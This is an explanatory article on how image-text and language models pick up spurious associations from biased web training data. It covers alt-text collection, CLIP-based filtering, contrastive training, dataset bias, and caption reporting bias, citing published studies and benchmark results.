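# Spurious associations that language and image-text models learn from biased training corpora

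## How models learn from image-text pairs and web text

Image-text models learn to connect pictures with words from millions or billions of images and the short texts that accompany them, mostly on web pages. People use these models to search photographs, sort them into categories and answer questions about them. Photographs often show things in their usual surroundings, so a model can learn to recognise an object partly by what tends to appear around it. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that one model, choosing among 1,000 names, correctly named 97.62% of polar bears photographed on snow but only 70.91% of those photographed on grass.

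A polar bear has the same shape on snow and on grass. If a model recognizes the bear only on snow, the likely explanation is that snow and the words "polar bear" appeared together so often in the training data that the model learned to use snow as evidence for the name. Researchers call such a link a spurious association: it held in training but fails in cases the model ought to handle. Language models that never process images can learn spurious associations too, because they learn from web text which words tend to occur together. How these associations get from web pages into a model's answers, and whether larger models, cleaner data or a different training method would remove them, depends a good deal on exactly what the model trains on and what the training adjusts.

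### Where the pairs come from

Image-text models train on image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and the text found or written for it. Web pages already contain such pairs because the HTML tag that places an image on a page can include an "alt" attribute, a short text for readers who cannot see the image.

According to WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), which defines HTML, alt-text should replace an image rather than describe it, and should never be something that could serve as the image's caption. In one of the standard's examples, a page reads like an adventure game, with the player in a field west of a house. The recommended alt-text is "The house is white, with a boarded front door", because it continues the story. The standard marks a bare description, "A white house, with a boarded front door", as wrong. For a company's logo at the head of a page, the right alt-text is the company's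 name.

Alt-text on web pages often doesn't describe the image. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a Google model trained on 1.8 billion pairs of images and lightly filtered alt-text. The paper's samples include a reasonable label, "motorcycle front wheel", but also "file london barge race 2 jpg" and a fragment that begins "thumbnail for version as of". The researchers removed any text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080", because such texts usually have nothing to do with the picture.

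OpenAI selected pairs more carefully for CLIP, the model that made this kind of training popular. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made a list of 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They then looked for pairs whose text contained one of the terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so that popular subjects would not dominate the dataset. This gave them 400 million pairs. OpenAI released the trained model but not the pairs.

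LAION-400M is the open substitute, and much of the research on spurious associations depends on it. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers assembled the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted every image tag that had alt-text, downloaded the images, and dropped duplicates and any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. Then they used OpenAI's released CLIP model to score the similarity between image and text in each remaining pair, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs were left. They published a list of image addresses with the texts and scores, so anyone who wants the images has to download them and gets only those still online.

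The similarity filter uses an older model to select the training data for newer ones. A pair that the first CLIP scored badly, for whatever reason, is missing from the data its successors learn from. The filter also removes a large share of the pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, puts the pool for LAION-5B, a later and larger collection, at 50 billion pairs before the CLIP step. The finished collection has 5.85 billion, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), which is fewer than one pair in eight.

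### Contrastive training

CLIP and ALIGN are contrastive models. Contrastive training gives an image and its own text similar vectors, and gives mismatched images and texts dissimilar ones. A vector here is a list of numbers, typically several hundred. Each model has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns pixels into a vector and a text encoder that turns a string of words into a vector with the same number of entries. The model then rescales both vectors to length one, so that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

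At the start the encoders' settings are random and the similarities mean nothing. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and computes all *N* × *N* similarities between the images and the texts in it. Only *N* of these belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to push those *N* up and the other *N*² − *N* down. Jia and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as the sum of two losses. The first treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's texts as the options:

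$$L_{\text{image→text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\sigma}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}e^{s_{km}/\sigma}}$$

The second swaps the roles, so that each text has to find its image:

$$L_{\text{text→image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\sigma}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}e^{s_{mk}/\sigma}}$$

Here $s_{km}$ is the cosine similarity between the image of pair *k* and the text of pair *m*, so $s_{kk}$ is the similarity within a true pair. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match. The loss is the average of its negative logarithm, which is zero when the model assigns every correct match a probability of 1. The temperature σ is a positive number, learned along with the model's other parameters, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP averages the same two losses instead of adding them.

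Suppose a batch holds three image-text pairs, and one image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two texts. At a temperature of 0.07, the value at which CLIP starts training, the correct text gets a probability of about 0.77 and the image contributes a loss of 0.26. At a temperature of 0.01, the same similarities give a probability above 0.999 and a loss close to zero.

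Real batches are far larger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. They had first tried to train a model to produce each image's text word by word, but gave this up because it learned slowly. The texts paired with web images vary so much that their exact wording is very hard to predict, and matching each image to its text is easier.

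The formulas compare a whole image with a whole text and contain no term for which region of the image the words refer to. The encoders can match a photograph of a polar bear to its caption by the animal's shape, by the snow, or by a mixture of the two, and the loss will be the same if the similarities are the same.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained contrastive model can sort images into categories it wasn't trained to sort, which is called zero-shot classification. This reuses the matching task from training. The user writes a short description for each category, usually by putting its name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the image. The model then picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector.

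The template is there because few texts in the training data are single words, and because a name alone can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the examples "crane" and "boxer". In ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 categories, "crane" is both a bird and a machine. A text encoder might associate "boxer" with an athlete when the dataset uses it for a dog. Adding "a type of pet" to the template helps the encoder associate "boxer" with the dog.

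Wang and colleagues tested their polar bears in this way, using a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and the 1,000 names of ImageNet, where the animal is called "ice bear". The model must pick one of the names, so a weak match to the right name produces a wrong answer whenever another name matches slightly better. It also gets no further training on the task, which might have corrected a bias. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that any biases left by the original training therefore reach the user directly.

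### Adding a language model

A generative vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and writes text in response, whereas a contrastive model scores supplied texts. Most chat assistants that accept images are generative.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the same web crawls that supply the image-text pairs. Given the text up to some point, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over trillions of positions. No one has to label the text, because the next token is already in it. To get a low loss, the model has to match its probabilities to the patterns in the corpus, including which things its writers tend to mention together.

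Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, showed that a language model can take images as input with few added parts. Their system, LLaVA, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna through a connector. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, $Z_v$. The connector is a single matrix, $W$, that converts them into vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for words, $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. The language model then processes the image vectors like extra words next to the user's question. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as the minimal template for models built around a language model.

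The training objective is still next-word prediction, with the image added to what the model may use. If *v* is the image, *q* the question and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ the words of the answer, training raises

$$p(\text{answer} \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid v, q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Liu and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those examples (early trials also used ChatGPT). It received human captions and lists of the objects in each picture with their coordinates, but not the images, so its answers could draw only on what people had written down or marked and on associations it had already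 learned about such scenes.

A model built like this can inherit spurious associations that its frozen encoder learned from image-text pairs and that its language model learned from its text corpus. The product above does not separate these two sources. When the question and the first words of an answer already make the next word likely, the model can score well on that word while using little information from the picture.

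### Models that train on images and text together

LLaVA joins two separately trained models, an approach called late fusion. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that most vision-language models still work this way. Several prominent recent models instead take in images from the beginning of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemini among them. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) contrasts this with the conventional practice of adding images late and in high proportion to an already trained language model.

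Some models do without a ready-made image encoder. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch alongside the rest of the network, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Recent models from Google's Gemma team and from Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder and feed small patches of pixels straight into the main network.

The usual training objective gives little reason to think that these designs escape the statistics of captions. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training one network from scratch on image patches interleaved with text, with the loss computed only on the text. The visual side of the network therefore learns whatever helps to predict the words that accompany images. Models that also learn to generate images are an exception, since part of their loss is computed on the image.

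### What outsiders can check

To show that a model's mistake comes from its training data, a researcher has to count how often two things appear together in the data and check whether the model's errors follow the counts. Anyone can do this with LAION-400M, but nobody outside OpenAI can do it with the company's own 400 million pairs. Qu and Xie (2025) faced this problem in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* when they wanted to compare LLaVA's accuracy with the statistics of its captions. The public LLaVA uses OpenAI's encoder, so they trained their own version using a CLIP that had learned from LAION-400M. They still counted words in captions as a stand-in for what the images show, so their counts miss anything the captions leave out.

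Testing a model's behaviour is less demanding because it requires only the model. The 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues compared are all public. They range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by the standards of current chat assistants. Some of them were trained on proprietary data, though, including OpenAI's collection and Google's WebLI, which has ten billion pairs. Similarly, Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights when it announced the model, but it had not disclosed the training datasets, according to the article *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

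The evidence linking errors to corpus statistics comes mainly from fairly small models, many of them contrastive, trained on LAION or similar collections. Outsiders can show that a leading commercial model makes the same kind of mistake, but they cannot count the relevant training pairs, and the mistake may have a different cause, such as a later stage of training that the developer has not described.

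## Dataset bias: how a collection of images differs from the world

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a collection of data and the population that people take it to represent. "Systematic" means that collecting more data in the same way would not remove the difference. A small sample can differ from the population by chance, but a corpus that overrepresents boats on open water will still do so after it doubles in size.

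An image corpus can only be called biased relative to a specified population. Torralba and Efros (2011) observed in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that it makes little sense to talk about an unbiased picture of the visual world without specifying the observer and the task, because a wandering bird sees a very different world from a wandering person. People who call a corpus biased may be comparing it with the world, with the situations in which they plan to use the model, or with an even spread over combinations of object and surroundings, and a corpus can match one of these without matching the other two.

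### One corpus, three comparisons

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 photographs of boats, 950 of them showing the boat on water and 50 showing it on land, on a trailer or in a shed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Suppose 60% of the country's boats are afloat on a given day. The corpus would then be biased relative to the world, because it shows far too high a share of boats afloat. But a harbour authority counting boats with a camera over the quay will see them afloat perhaps 99% of the time. The corpus is about right for that use, and a representative sample of the country's boats would be worse. For an insurer who inspects boats in winter storage, the same corpus would be badly biased.

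The even spread is a stricter standard. A researcher who wants a model to recognise boats by their hulls, whatever is underneath, would want as many images of boats on land as on water, and also plenty of images of land and of water without boats. A perfect sample of the world fails this standard, because water is evidence for a boat in the world and would be in the sample too. Correcting a corpus to match the world can therefore leave the link between boats and water intact.

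Torralba and Efros asked how to make sure that a classifier recognizes boats by the boat itself and not by the water below it. They answered that it needs many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea with no boat in them, and they called a poor supply of such counterexamples "negative set bias". They also noted that nobody can measure exactly how a dataset differs from the world, because the comparison would need another dataset to represent the world, and that one could be biased too.

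### How the differences get in

Some of the difference arises before anyone builds a corpus, because people choose what to photograph and how. Torralba and Efros call the preference for certain kinds of images selection bias, and the habits of picture-taking capture bias. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), capture bias covers both the camera and the photographer's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. The best-known habit is putting the object in the middle of the frame. Torralba and Efros found a less obvious one when they searched Google's images for "mug" and almost all the mugs had the handle on the right.

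Which images people then post depends on the website. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, compared three large collections: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million image-text pairs from web pages; and DataComp, with about a billion pairs from Common Crawl. The Flickr images more often show outdoor scenes and people doing things together. DataComp has many logos, advertisements and single products on plain backgrounds, and the fewest kinds of object per image. CC falls in between. A model can learn much more about what usually surrounds an object from a holiday photograph than from a picture of a product on a white background.

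Web pages also add stock phrases to the text that accompanies images. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions that contrastive models score as close to images of a given class. Some of these descriptions were phrases like "Click to enlarge photo of", followed by the class name. Such phrases don't describe the class, but they probably accompanied many photographs in the training data.

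The crawler takes only images that have alt-text. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey which found that 22.1% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have none. The alt-texts are also biased, because people use different names for the same thing ("grass" or "lawn") and leave much of the picture unmentioned.

### Filtering with an existing model

The last step is the CLIP similarity filter, which both LAION and DataComp use. An older CLIP model scores how well each image matches its caption, so the scores reflect that model's mistakes. Suppose the older model treats snow as evidence for the words "polar bear". It might then score a correctly captioned bear on snow at 0.33 and an equally well captioned bear on grass at 0.28. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter keeps the first pair and drops the second. Snow then appears in a larger share of polar bear images in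 the filtered corpus than on the web, and a new model trained on that corpus sees fewer polar bears without snow that could correct the association.

The polar bear case is an inference from how the filter works, but there is evidence of the same pattern for people and places. *Who's in and who's out?* audited the filter on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, keeping the best-scoring 30%. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, more often than pairs in any other common language, as expected for a filter trained on English. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed far more often than pairs from any other category of website. Among images where face-recognition software found a single face, it labelled 42% more as male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

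The filter also changed how often words appeared together. Texts containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned a woman than when they mentioned a man, and the reverse held for "technology" and "career". This is roughly what one would expect if the filter passed on its own associations, but the audit can't establish that it did. Image-text pairs about one group may come from websites with better alt-text, and a filter without such associations would then also keep more of them.

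In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared models trained on three English datasets of five billion image-text pairs each. One dataset was filtered by CLIP, one by the team's own classifier, and one was sampled at random. The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on standard Western-centred benchmarks, but both filtered datasets did worse than the random sample on other tasks, especially those that use objects and landmarks from many parts of the world.

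### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros compared datasets with one another because no one has the whole visual world to compare them with. If two datasets were both fair samples of the same world, it should be hard to tell which one an image came from. They trained a simple classifier, a linear support vector machine, to identify an image's source, using 1,000 training images from each of 12 well-known datasets. The best version was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

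This was partly expected, because some datasets contained street scenes and others single objects. So the test was repeated on cars alone, cropped from the pictures in five datasets. The classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using much larger collections whose makers had aimed for variety. They trained a modern neural network on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp, and it identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from a set of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. The lowest accuracy, 62.8%, came from a combination that included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same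 web archive. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the YFCC, CC and DataComp task, despite having unlimited time to browse labelled examples.

Memorising the training images can't explain these results, since the test images were new. As a check, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise which dataset each training image belonged to, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The real datasets therefore differ in some consistent way, though the accuracy alone doesn't show how.

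### What gives a dataset away

Zeng and colleagues tried to find out by removing most of the information from each image and training a new classifier on what was left. A classifier they trained on the original images, in a somewhat shorter run, reached 82.0% accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
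| Estimated distance of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description written by a model | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

They concluded that the datasets differ substantially in content and in the shapes of things, and that low-level traces such as compression matter less.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They noticed that the three collections contain images of different sizes. A classifier needs all its inputs at one size, and enlarging a small image leaves different fine traces from shrinking a large one. To test whether classifiers use these traces, they generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three trained classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size common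 in CC, the classifiers assigned about half to CC.

They also built images containing only the errors that resizing introduces, by shrinking each picture, enlarging it to its original size and taking the difference between the two versions. Classifiers trained on these images scored 88% to 89%, better than on the originals. This result is less decisive than it looks, because resizing loses the most detail at the edges of objects, so the difference images still contain outlines. Classifiers that Zeng and colleagues trained on outlines alone had scored 73%.

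To measure content without the traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou used an existing vision model, DINOv2, to sort the images into three clusters by similarity, without using dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time. The researchers concluded that differences in content are much smaller than earlier work suggested. But clustering finds the largest divisions in a set of images, and the datasets may all share those divisions, such as people versus landscapes. Two datasets could show polar bears on snow at quite different rates, and clustering could still fail to separate them.

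The one-sentence descriptions are better evidence on this point because traces of resizing can hardly survive in a sentence, except where they cause the model to describe the picture wrongly. The descriptions still identified the dataset almost 64% of the time. So the content of the three collections seems to differ, but a good part of the remaining accuracy may come from image processing.

Image-text models also retain traces of how an image was processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could identify the type of compression, sharpening or resizing from some contrastive models' image vectors with more than 80% accuracy. If shops compress product photographs differently from how hobbyists compress holiday pictures, a model could in principle learn to use compression as evidence for what an image shows.

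### From a difference to a harm

If a classifier can tell two image collections apart, the collections differ, but the difference doesn't necessarily harm a model trained on either one. For example, Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to make sharper, high-resolution copies of DataComp images, then trained a classifier to separate the copies from the originals. It succeeded 95% of the time, even though each copy had the same content as its original.

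The test can also miss a harmful bias. If photographers everywhere put the object in the middle of the frame, every dataset will share that bias and no classifier can use it to tell the datasets apart, even though they all differ from the world.

Showing that dataset bias does harm requires measuring a model's performance. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find images containing cars and scored them by average precision, which reaches 100% when every image with a car ranks above every image without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on test images from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on images from other datasets. The drop ranged from 7% of the original score for classifiers trained on the PASCAL dataset to 73% for those trained on Caltech-101. Some of the drop may occur because the datasets define "car" differently.

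Liu and He also compared the modern collections, using the losses of models that learn from images without labels because these collections share no labelled task. On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. On DataComp, the model trained on LAION had almost as low a loss as DataComp's own model (1.787 against 1.772), while the one trained on YFCC had a much higher loss (2.668). These losses don't directly measure how often a model gives wrong answers.

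Image-text models may learn centre bias from the photographic habit of placing the subject in the middle of the frame. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 418 photographs of a small object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models had to choose the correct description, which named both the object and the furniture, from four options. All 17 contrastive models did worse when the small object was off-centre, with accuracy falling by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 62.9% to 31.9%.

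A pot on a chair and a pot beside it differ in more than position. Chew and colleagues therefore pasted small pictures of clothes, food, animals and vehicles onto textured backgrounds, keeping their size fixed and varying only their position. The gap remained but was far smaller. With the smallest pictures, four CLIP models averaged 25.5% at the centre and 22.1% near the edge. Most of the gap in the photographs may therefore have causes other than position.

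Chew and colleagues trace errors on off-centre objects to the model itself. Many CLIP models combine information from an image's patches into one vector, which draws mainly on the central patches even when other parts of the network have encoded the object at the edge. Changing that last step, without retraining, raised off-centre accuracy in the photographs by 8.9 points on average across four models. The paper mentions photographers' habits only as a motivation, drawn from research on where people look in a picture.

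This explains how the information gets lost, but not why the model favours the centre. Training determines how much each patch contributes, so a corpus full of centred objects could well be the cause. The direct test would be to train the same model on two corpora that differ only in object position. Chew and colleagues did not do this, nor did they measure where objects appear in the training images.

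## Reporting bias: what captions mention and leave out

The text in an image-text pair is selective too. A photograph of a kitchen shows dozens of objects, each with its own parts, colour and position, but its caption might mention only three of them. Reporting bias is people's tendency to leave out what is obvious or irrelevant when they speak or write.

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses "reporting bias" to mean the difference between how the world is and how people describe it in text. The paper concerns programs that collect general knowledge by counting statements, on the assumption that frequent statements are more likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. If these counts reflected how often the events happen, people would murder almost four times as often as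 they breathe.

Gordon and Van Durme's other counts show the same pattern. "Was late" occurred fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" appeared 400 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen". The size of the distortion depends partly on the method of counting. KNEXT, a program they used to extract general claims from text, produced more claims that people breathe than claims that people murder. One reason is that KNEXT discards statements about murder that name no victim.

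It's hard to tell from text alone whether a writer left something out or it wasn't there. Image-text pairs make this easier because anyone can compare the caption with the image.

### Why people leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by following unstated maxims. They give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and express themselves clearly (manner). Gordon and Van Durme explain much of reporting bias by the maxim of quantity. People rarely write "the man with two legs", because readers already assume he has two, but they do write about a man with one leg. Gordon and Van Durme add that people favour what interests them. For example, a report on a forest fire will count the houses destroyed but probably not the chipmunks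 killed.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that caption writers will usually omit:

- **Spatial relations.** For a picture of two pets, people will write "a cat and a dog" and not "a cat left of a dog". The longer version gives information that no one asked for, and it leaves open whose left is meant.
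- **Counts.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and few readers care about the exact number.
- **Negation.** There is no reason to write that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots.
- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it's too obvious to add that the ball will come down afterwards.

The same reasoning can explain why caption writers would name the scene and leave out an object's parts. A reader who sees the word "horse" already knows that the animal has four legs, hooves and a mane, but not where it is. Adding "on a beach" is therefore more informative than adding "with four legs".

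But this argument applies only to surroundings that a reader couldn't guess. A writer who follows the maxim of quantity should mention the grass under a polar bear but leave out the snow. Leaving out the snow hardly protects an image-text model from associating it with polar bears, because the snow is still in the image paired with the words "polar bear".

### How rare the omitted information is

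To test their predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched the text of four datasets for keywords. LAION-2B contains about two billion English image-text pairs from the web, and COCO contains everyday photographs captioned by paid annotators. The other two datasets are the training data of the generative vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo.

The keywords were "two" to "ten" and the matching numerals for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, "before" and "after" for time, and "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for spatial relations. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked 100 matches for each skill in each collection by hand to see whether the text expressed the relation and the image showed it. In LAION-2B, for example, 8.8% of captions contained a number word, but only about a fifth of these seemed to count something visible,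 or an estimated 1.7% of all captions.

| Estimated share of texts | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO captions | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

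These figures are rough. The spatial list has only four phrases, so a caption with "behind" or "next to" doesn't count. The researchers dropped "on" because on the web it mostly appears in phrases such as "on sale". Besides reporting bias, LAION's figures are also low because much alt-text isn't meant to describe the picture. COCO's annotators were all describing pictures, and they used far more spatial and counting language. They still almost never used negation or mentioned time, though they had been told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future.

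About two million examples make up 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions, but a training batch of 32,768 pairs would contain only about 33. Kamath and colleagues also note that when such words do appear, they tend to come after the mention of the picture's most noticeable content. A contrastive model can usually match a caption to its image from that content alone.

### What the models fail to do

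Kamath and colleagues then tested models on each skill with multiple-choice questions, though generative models answered the counting questions with a number. The spatial test had 412 photographs of two household objects, and the counting test had 507 images with two to ten objects. In the negation test, models had to pick the true caption for each of 800 images from four options such as "a photo of a cup that is not red". In the temporal test, they had to decide whether each of 200 images showed the moment before or after an event. People scored 100% on all four tests.

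| Accuracy (%) | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
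| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The newest of these models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems. They are more useful for the two CLIP models, whose training captions came from LAION and can be inspected. Both models scored close to chance on spatial relations and not far above chance on time.

The models did much worse than guessing on negation. Three of the four captions are false because they deny something the image shows, and the correct one denies something it doesn't show. A model that ignores the word "not" will pick the caption whose attribute best matches the image, which is one of the three false ones. Kamath and colleagues confirmed that CLIP's accuracy on negated attributes was roughly 100% minus its accuracy on the same attributes without "not".

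Relative to guessing, CLIP did best on counting, which is also the most common of the four in LAION. This fits the idea that models fail at what captions omit, although the images in the counting test originally came from LAION too, which may have helped. The pattern is less consistent across models. Molmo's training data has a smaller share of spatial and temporal language than LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo did better on both tests. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which a keyword search misses. The models differ in other ways, so the scores alone can't establish that omissions in captions cause the failures, though a small fine-tuning test on counting gave some support to that explanation.

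Kamath and colleagues tested a version of the small CLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It scored lower on every skill except negation, where it reached 15.5%. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same information English speakers do. That is a lot to infer from one model, especially since a shared habit of omission wouldn't explain a drop as large as the one in its counting score, from 43.4% to 23.3%.

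### Habit or difficulty

Caption writers might omit these four kinds of information because they are hard to put into words, not because they seem obvious. To test this, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the captions collected for Molmo). The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. The researchers then counted by hand how many of the 100 captions written under each set of instructions contained each kind of information.

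| Captions out of 100 that contained | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's instructions | PixMo's instructions | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The images were the same each time, so differences between photographs can't explain the results. Negation and time went from appearing in almost none of the captions to about half when people were asked for them. The instructions from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions, and those became more common while time did not. People evidently can express this information without much difficulty, but usually don't unless someone asks.

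COCO's caption writers were not allowed to describe the past or future, so the COCO column is a poor baseline for time. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo columns are better evidence, and those writers mentioned time just as rarely.

Longer captions only partly reduced these omissions. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, 10 of 50 captions contained spatial relations and 25 contained counts, about double the earlier rates. None contained negation or references to time.

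### Scenes and parts

The most important question for spurious associations is whether captions mention context features, such as the scene and accompanying objects, more often than core features, such as an animal's legs or a mug's handle. Kamath and colleagues didn't count words for parts, and there seems to be no such count for any web corpus. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted mentions of 146 concepts in the captions of LAION-400M. Their fifteen groups of concepts include scenes, weather and textures, but not parts of objects.

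Caption writers often leave out body parts, even though nearly everyone in a photograph has visible ones. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) sorted everything mentioned in the captions of 31,783 Flickr photographs into types. Each photograph had five captions, written for research by different people. At least one of the five mentioned a person for 94.2% of the photographs, the scene for 79.7% and a body part for 28.0%. Among the photographs where a caption mentioned a person, at most about 30% had a caption that mentioned a body part.

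Multiplying the number of things of each type by how often captions mention them gives about 95,000 mentions of scenes and 19,000 of body parts, or roughly six scene mentions for every ten captions and one body-part mention for every eight.

People describe a picture very differently when they have to do it piece by piece. For *Visual Genome* (2016), paid workers described many regions of each image separately, which produced an average of about 21 objects per image. The Flickr captions that Plummer and colleagues studied mention 3.2 things each. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) sorted the labelled things in Visual Genome and found that 25.2% were parts, such as arms, tails and wheels, and only 4.9% were locations. That ratio of about five to one is the reverse of the one in the Flickr captions, where scenes outnumbered body parts five to one. The comparison is only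 approximate, because the two sets of categories don't match exactly and a picture usually has one location and many parts. But it shows that people can see and name parts when the task calls for it.

People also mention an object's parts when those parts distinguish it from similar objects. *TROPE* (Feinglass and Yang, 2024) compared captions for everyday photographs with captions from datasets of bird and flower species. Words that often introduce a part, such as "with" and "has", were more common in the bird and flower captions, while "on" and "in", which place one thing relative to another, were more common in the everyday ones. This evidence is indirect, because "with" can also introduce a companion, as in "a man with a dog". Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Grice's maxims, since the colour of a beak is worth mentioning when the reader wants to know the species.

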